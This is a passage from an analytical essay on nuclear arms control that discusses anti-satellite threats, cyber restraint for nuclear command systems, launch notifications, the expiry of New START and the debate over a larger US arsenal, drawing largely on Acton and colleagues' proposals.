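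Russia has sent its own manoeuvring satellite, Kosmos-2589, to geostationary orbit. Ars Technica called it a suspected inspector or attack satellite. The Space Review had expected it to give Russia its first anti-satellite capability in that orbit, using technology from the Nivelir programme. Russia seems to have moved beyond testing in low orbit. General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, said in April 2026 that Russia was fielding operational anti-satellite weapons, according to Ars Technica's *US Space Command* (2026).

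Around the end of that month, the American inspection satellite USA-325 passed within 13 kilometres of Kosmos-2589, according to observations quoted in Behind the Black's *Multiple Russian, Chinese, and American satellites in maneuvering dance in orbit* (2026). That is about a twentieth of the minimum distance Acton and colleagues proposed. Kosmos-2589 was then at about 98 degrees east, inside the gap they had identified in American radar coverage.

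This episode suggests a drawback that Acton and colleagues do not discuss. If Russia had put Kosmos-2589 on its list, the American approach would have broken the rules. A state could therefore use a keep-out zone to protect a suspected weapon from close inspection, and the United States would lose some of its best evidence about what such satellites can do. The zones might be more acceptable if the agreement allowed an occasional declared inspection, though that would weaken the rule that makes an approach suspicious.

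Diplomacy has produced a more limited norm. In April 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of ground-launched missiles against satellites. That December the UN General Assembly called on other states to do the same, over Russian and Chinese opposition. The norm should reduce debris but does not cover co-orbital weapons or close approaches. China had not responded to American risk-reduction proposals by June 2024, according to an Arms Control Association report cited by the Atlantic Council (2026).

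### Nuclear weapons in orbit

Keep-out zones would not help against another weapon that American officials say Russia is developing, a nuclear device that would wait in orbit and then explode, because it could destroy satellites in low orbit indiscriminately without approaching any one of them. *Space Nukes Are Bad* (Acton, 2024) explains Russia's interest as a response to American plans for thousands of small military satellites, which would be hard to destroy one at a time. If Acton is right, spreading functions across many satellites, which he favours for warning sensors, has also made an indiscriminate weapon more attractive to Moscow.

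Acton worries most that each side would be tempted to act first. An American president who learned that Russian nuclear weapons were in orbit might destroy them with conventional missiles before Vladimir Putin could use them. If Putin expected that, he would have a reason to detonate them early. Acton thinks this is much more likely than the same race between nuclear forces on the ground, because the Russian explosion would be in space and the American strike would not be nuclear. In his scenario, the United States destroys three of the weapons, and Russia then fires ordinary nuclear missiles into space and destroys the satellites anyway.

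Acton recommends that American diplomats explain to other countries how much they would lose if Russia used a nuclear weapon in orbit, and urge their leaders to raise it with Putin. He also wants the Pentagon to consider the radiation hardening that Hays and Mineiro recommend, and Washington to prepare for talks on a ban. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty already forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit, but it has no definitions or means of verification. A new ban would be useful only if it supplied both, and Acton asks American agencies to find out whether that is possible. Because the United States would gain more from this ban than Russia would, he thinks Washington would have to accept a second ban that favoured Moscow. He calls these proposals half measures that are better than nothing. Russia was still developing such a weapon in July 2026, according to the U.S. Space Force.

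### Restraint in computer networks

The norm that Acton suggested in 2019 would cover cyber espionage as well as sabotage, which a state may not be able to tell apart in time. In his 2020 article on cyber warfare, Acton gives other reasons to worry about spying on nuclear networks. Even if analysts conclude that foreign code only copies data, the intruder could use the same weakness to send in something destructive. The stolen data might also help an enemy find and destroy mobile missiles. And a state that discovers an intruder knows that some of its cyber defences have failed, whereas it rarely learns whether its camouflage has fooled a spy satellite.

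The victim may also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. Richard Clarke, a White House official, said officials assumed Iraq was responsible. The hackers turned out to be teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

Acton's full proposal is an agreement not to conduct any cyber operations against another state's nuclear forces or C3I. The states would first have to decide which dual-use systems it covered. Inspectors could not verify compliance in the usual way, but Acton thinks deterrence might enforce the agreement, because each state would be scanning its own networks and a state that cheated would risk discovery and retaliation in kind.

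Enforcement is the weakest part of the proposal. Acton warns that a sophisticated attack might go unnoticed, so a state could expect to get away with cheating. If the victim did notice and retaliated in kind, it would interfere with the other side's nuclear command during a crisis, which the agreement is meant to prevent.

Acton cites a 2015 agreement as evidence that cyber norms can work. In it, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not steal commercial secrets to help their countries' companies. In 2018 an American counterintelligence agency found that Chinese cyber activity was lower than before the agreement. But giving up commercial theft is easier than giving up intelligence on an enemy's nuclear forces, which a state may want for purely defensive reasons, such as spotting preparations for an attack. He replies that states would have an especially strong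 incentive to comply with an agreement meant to prevent nuclear war.

Scholars disagree about how serious the danger is. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of how a US-Chinese crisis might escalate, notes that some researchers have found little evidence that cyber capabilities affect conflicts between states. It examines leaders' views and military practice in both countries and concludes that the risk of inadvertent escalation cannot be dismissed. Experts from the Carnegie Endowment and China, including Li, have discussed possible remedies in an unofficial dialogue.

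Acton's smaller steps are more practical. He suggests that states assure one another that only a head of state or government can approve a cyber operation against another state's nuclear forces or C3I. He also wants U.S. planners to give the president at least one option that does not target those systems. An enemy could not check that Washington was following this procedure, but the procedure could still prevent a rash operation.

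### The promise that lapsed

Until February 2026, New START gave some of these systems legal protection by barring the United States and Russia from interfering with the satellites and other sensors that each used to check the other's compliance. Al Majalla's *How Satellites Can Save Arms Control* explains that such provisions forbid each side from destroying or degrading those systems, or otherwise preventing them from gathering information.

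The promise lapsed with the treaty on 5 February. CFR's *Nukes Without Limits* (2026) points out that the promise had also given each country some confidence that the other was not attacking its early-warning systems. If a warning satellite stops working now, analysts have more reason to suspect that an attack has begun.

The old promise was narrower than Acton's proposal in some ways. It did not include China, set no minimum distance between satellites, and did not protect the communication satellites that would carry a launch order. But it applied in both low and high orbits, and both governments had already accepted it. CFR lists renewing the promise among the priorities for future US-Russian talks, and doing so would probably be easier than negotiating keep-out zones.

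## What does Acton want the United States, Russia and China to disclose and limit?

New START also contained the last agreed limits on American and Russian nuclear forces. The treaty had more than four years to run when Acton and colleagues published their report in 2021, and they advised the two governments to start negotiating a successor. They wanted the new treaty to cover only strategic offensive arms, the long-range weapons each country can use to strike the other's homeland, because talks that tried to settle everything at once might collapse.

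They proposed nine more measures to cover what that treaty would leave out. Six are politically binding promises, including the keep-out zones around satellites, and the other three are treaties for the longer term. Of the measures that involve China, they expect an agreement to announce rocket and missile launches to meet the least political resistance.

### Launch notices

In January 1995 Russia mistook a research rocket launched off the Norwegian coast for an American nuclear missile. Russian commanders feared that an American attack on their nuclear forces might begin with a few missiles, perhaps just one, fired at key command posts. So the single rocket set off a chain of warnings that reached President Boris Yeltsin within four minutes. According to Acton and colleagues, he activated his "nuclear briefcase" and ordered the rocket forces to prepare to launch. The Russian military worked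 out that the rocket was harmless only after he had given that order.

False alarms like this are more dangerous in a crisis. An enemy might also think that preparations for a test are preparations for an attack, and strike the launch site first. As China acquires the ability to launch under attack, the same dangers could arise between China and the United States.

Some governments already notify each other of launches. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do so in 1988, and China and Russia in 2009. The Hague Code of Conduct, a politically binding document from 2002, calls for notice of space launches. Acton and colleagues list five gaps:

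- China and the United States have not agreed to notify each other of any launches.
- The range thresholds are long. Russia and the United States report tests of ground-launched ballistic missiles only above 5,500 kilometres, and China and Russia only above 2,000. A shorter test from a ship near a rival's coast could still look like an attack.
- No state has promised notice of boost-glide tests. These are easier to misread than ballistic missile tests because a glider can manoeuvre.
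- No state has promised notice of missile-defence tests, in which either the interceptor or its target might look like an offensive missile.
- No agreement requires notice of sub-orbital space launches, which fall back to Earth without reaching orbit. The 1995 rocket was one of these.

Under the proposed agreement, China, Russia and the United States would notify one another of all space launches, including sub-orbital ones that rise above 500 kilometres. They would report a ballistic missile test if the planned distance or altitude exceeded 500 kilometres, and a boost-glide test if the distance exceeded 500 kilometres or the speed exceeded 2 kilometres per second. Similar thresholds would apply to interceptors and their targets, based on how far or high they would go if nothing stopped them.

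A government would send its notice at least 24 hours before the start of a launch window, which could last up to seven days. It would give the type and number of launches, the launch area, and the expected impact area or direction of flight. Within 48 hours of a launch, it would confirm how many rockets it had fired and when. It would also report cancellations.

The agreement would not need inspectors. A launch can cause a false alarm only if another country detects it, and that country would know whether it had received notice. A government that didn't announce a test would raise the very suspicion the agreement is meant to prevent. A country could still disguise an attack as an announced test, but it would have to stay close to the number, place and time it had announced.

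The 1995 incident also shows the proposal's limits. A three-country agreement would not have applied to Norway. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews. Each government would still have to make sure that notices reached the people watching its sensors.

Some officials may worry that launch notices would help foreign spies. Acton and colleagues expect this concern to be greatest in China, which can avoid notifying even Russia by firing in other directions or by invoking an exemption for "special cases". They reply that a day's notice would reveal little that rivals could not already learn. Warning satellites already watch for launches continuously, and photographic satellites are likely to spot the preparations. States usually issue safety warnings before tests over the ocean, and spy planes could rarely get close to a test over land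 without entering another country's airspace.

China might also fear that agreeing to notices would bring pressure for further concessions. But it has given similar notice before, when it announced missile tests in advance during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96.

### Notices in 2026

In August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries asked all states, especially those with nuclear weapons, to give at least 24 hours' notice of space launches and of tests of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles. The list of signatories in Sputnik's *美国及另外40国呼吁对发射弹道导弹进行提前通报* (2026) includes neither China nor Russia. The signatories said that recent missile tests in the Pacific had fallen short of the usual practice, according to Popov's *США и еще 40 стран потребовали предупреждать о запусках ракет за сутки* (2026). Their request resembles Acton's proposal but leaves out boost-glide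 missiles, missile-defence tests and shorter-range missiles.

The Russian Foreign Ministry called the US request for notice of missile launches legally unfounded and muddled, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). But it also said that Russia and the United States still send each other such notices, so the exchange that began in 1988 seems to have outlasted New START. Acton and colleagues wrote that the 1988 agreement became legally binding when it was incorporated into New START, so its legal status is now less clear.

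### Seven other measures

The remaining proposals are meant to stabilize deterrence by reducing countries' fears that a rival has more weapons than it admits, or that it could destroy or block their means of retaliation. The last three in the table would be treaties.

| Measure | Parties | Fear it addresses | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data on sea-launched missiles | US, Russia | The other side has more missiles than it really does | Concern about revealing naval forces |
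| Inspections of empty warhead stores | US, Russia | Nuclear warheads are hidden near a possible front | Either side can veto a site |
| Openness about missile defences in Europe | US, Russia | American sites could stop Russian missiles or launch attacks | US reluctance to reveal interceptor speeds |
| Halt to fissile material production | US, China | China will try to match US warhead numbers | China probably wants to be able to make more |
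| Ban on space-based missile defences | All three | The US could block retaliation | American hopes for a complete defence |
| Equal limits on launchers and bombers | All three | Missiles could destroy leaders and nuclear forces | Chinese secrecy, and US wishes to build up first |
| Cap on all nuclear warheads | US, Russia | Russia has many weapons that no treaty limits | Russian lack of interest, and verification |

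Acton and his colleagues propose that each side confidentially declare, twice a year, how many nuclear cruise missiles, conventional cruise missiles and conventional boost-glide missiles it has deployed at sea, in two range categories. Neither side would say which ships carried which missiles. Acton and his colleagues prefer declarations to limits because they think limits would be almost impossible to negotiate.

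The inspections of warhead stores are meant to reduce the risk of a mistaken attack in places such as Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. In a conventional war, NATO might bomb a store there to prevent the use of nuclear warheads that it wrongly believed were inside. Russia and the United States would agree on two to five pairs of sites, and inspectors with radiation detectors would have up to twelve hours at each site. But even a successful inspection would show only that a store held no nuclear warheads that day, because the inspection could take place as late as sixty days after the two sides chose the site, which would give the host time to move warheads out and bring them back later.

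Russia fears that the interceptors at Aegis Ashore, the American missile-defence sites in Europe, could stop its long-range missiles. It also fears that the launchers, adapted from ones that fire cruise missiles from ships, could be used to attack it. Acton and his co-authors suggest that Russia send a ship to watch interceptor tests near Hawaii and measure the interceptors' top speed with its own instruments. The United States would promise not to put offensive missiles in the launchers. If the two sides could not find a way to verify that promise from the outside, Russian inspectors could look inside some of the launchers.

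The launcher treaty would limit each country's combined total of bombers, submarine missile launchers and launchers for ground-based missiles with ranges above 475 kilometres. The authors chose that figure instead of the traditional 500 to avoid arguing about the range of the SSC-8, a Russian cruise missile that they think almost certainly violated an earlier treaty. The United States would count its Aegis Ashore launchers, and in return China and Russia would agree to leave sea-launched cruise missiles unlimited. In 2021 the three countries seemed to have roughly equal totals, but China has since been building hundreds of missile silos, so that estimate needs checking.

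A cap on all warheads would be much harder to verify. New START limited about 2,700 American and Russian warheads on long-range missiles, less than a quarter of the two countries' combined stock. Inspectors are not allowed to look directly at a warhead because its design is secret. A country could therefore cheat by passing off an empty container as a warhead, pretending to dismantle it and keeping a real one. Researchers have designed equipment that would test an object and show inspectors only an approved result, but Acton and colleagues say it is far from ready.

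### One trade in detail

Some of these measures would benefit one side much more than the other, so Acton and colleagues expect governments to negotiate them in packages. In one package, China and the United States would make politically binding promises to stop producing fissile material (the highly enriched uranium and plutonium needed for nuclear weapons) and not to test or deploy missile defences in space.

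China would give up the option of making material for a much larger arsenal. The United States stopped production almost thirty years before the report and has more material than it needs, so it would give up almost nothing in this part of the deal and would have to offer something else. Chinese experts worry about space-based defences because, at least in theory, these defences are the most plausible way for the United States to block Chinese retaliation.

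In return, Washington would gain some assurance that China could not match its warhead numbers. US military intelligence judged that China's existing material was not enough to do so. Beijing would be safer from a defence that might one day undermine its deterrent. The two countries would also exchange confidential figures on their holdings, so Beijing would learn more about the American stockpile.

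The two governments could verify some of this. Satellites can show whether plutonium facilities are idle. To check uranium plants, inspectors would need to go inside and take samples, which both countries would have to allow. Neither side could fully verify the other's stockpile figures, because inspectors could not measure the material in classified weapon parts. A single test of a space weapon might also escape notice, but the authors think a state would need a long series of tests to build a useful defence and would struggle to hide them all.

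In 2021, a promise not to deploy space-based interceptors seemed a small concession for Washington, because Acton and colleagues thought cost and technical difficulty made the United States unlikely ever to deploy a meaningful space-based defence. President Trump has since revived the idea with Golden Dome, his plan to defend the whole country against missiles. Beijing would now gain more from such a promise, but Washington would find it harder to make.

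China's side of the trade has changed too. US estimates cited by Acton and Panda put its arsenal in the low 200s of warheads in 2019 and the low 600s by 2024, and on course to exceed 1,000 by 2030. A halt now would restrain China less than one in 2021 if it built the new warheads from old material. If it is making new material, a halt would restrain it more, but China would also be giving up more by agreeing. Either way, even 1,000 warheads would be far fewer than the nearly 3,800 the United States has, so a halt could still prevent China from catching up.

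### The state of talks

New START expired in February, and no treaty has replaced it. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal that neither the United States nor Russia would do anything drastic for six months. Russia had offered to keep observing the treaty's limits, but the United States declined, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In late September a Kremlin spokesman said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In July Acton and Panda knew of no evidence that either country had exceeded the old limits, but they did not expect this restraint to last much longer.

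On 19 November 2026, Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Their statement, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It sets no date or agenda for the talks. Launch notices would suit such a dialogue well because they don't limit any country's forces.

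The record of recent talks gives reasons for caution. The United States broke off its last regular talks with Russia on nuclear stability after Russia invaded Ukraine. China and the United States last held a formal meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Chinese and American officials have met quietly this year to discuss American claims that China has resumed nuclear testing.

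China has traditionally refused to negotiate until the two larger powers make deep cuts. Xi did not repeat that condition before the summit, but that morning Trump said the Chinese wanted him to give up 2,000 weapons, more than the United States now deploys. *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit* (Cole, 2026) quotes an International Crisis Group analyst who thought China had avoided committing to three-way nuclear negotiations.

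### The case for more weapons

Many American officials and analysts doubt that agreements like these are the right answer. One reason is Russia's record, since its illegal cruise missile led to the collapse of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. (Russia complains that the United States keeps abandoning treaties.) Another is China's refusal to negotiate, since limits agreed only with Russia would leave China free to expand its arsenal, which is growing the fastest.

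Supporters of a larger arsenal also believe that damage limitation makes American promises to more than thirty allies credible. American planners usually assign two warheads to each missile silo, so every hundred new Chinese silos would require another 200 warheads, about a ninth of the number the United States now deploys. Planners also have to consider fighting China and Russia at once. Acton and Panda cite an article by Vipin Narang and Pranay Vaddi, one of Acton's co-authors in 2021, as an example of this argument.

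The opposing school holds that damage limitation would fail however many weapons the United States built, because its rivals would add or protect enough of their own to retaliate. It also holds that allies doubt American promises because they do not trust Washington, and that more warheads would not change this.

Acton has sided with this school elsewhere, but he and Panda say they will not try to settle the dispute in their July 2026 paper because there is too little evidence. They argue instead that a build-up would fail even by its supporters' own standards, because Russia would match it, China would keep building, and the United States would need still more weapons to cover the new targets.

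They also think the United States is badly prepared for such a race. It could start by loading stored warheads onto existing missiles, but a long competition would require new plutonium cores. The official goal is 80 a year, but the Los Alamos laboratory has recently made fewer than ten. Modernizing the existing force is projected to cost $946 billion through 2034, without making it much larger.

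This is a strong argument against expecting an easy American advantage, but weaker evidence that restraint would work. China roughly tripled its arsenal between 2019 and 2024, while New START still limited American forces, so supporters of an American build-up can fairly say that American restraint did not stop China's expansion. Acton and his co-authors can reply that much of China's worry was about American missile defences, which New START did not limit.

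Limits can benefit even planners who want to be able to destroy enemy weapons. Acton and Panda recall a joke among arms controllers that some of New START's biggest fans were the military's nuclear targeters, because the treaty gave them a fixed number of regularly inspected targets.
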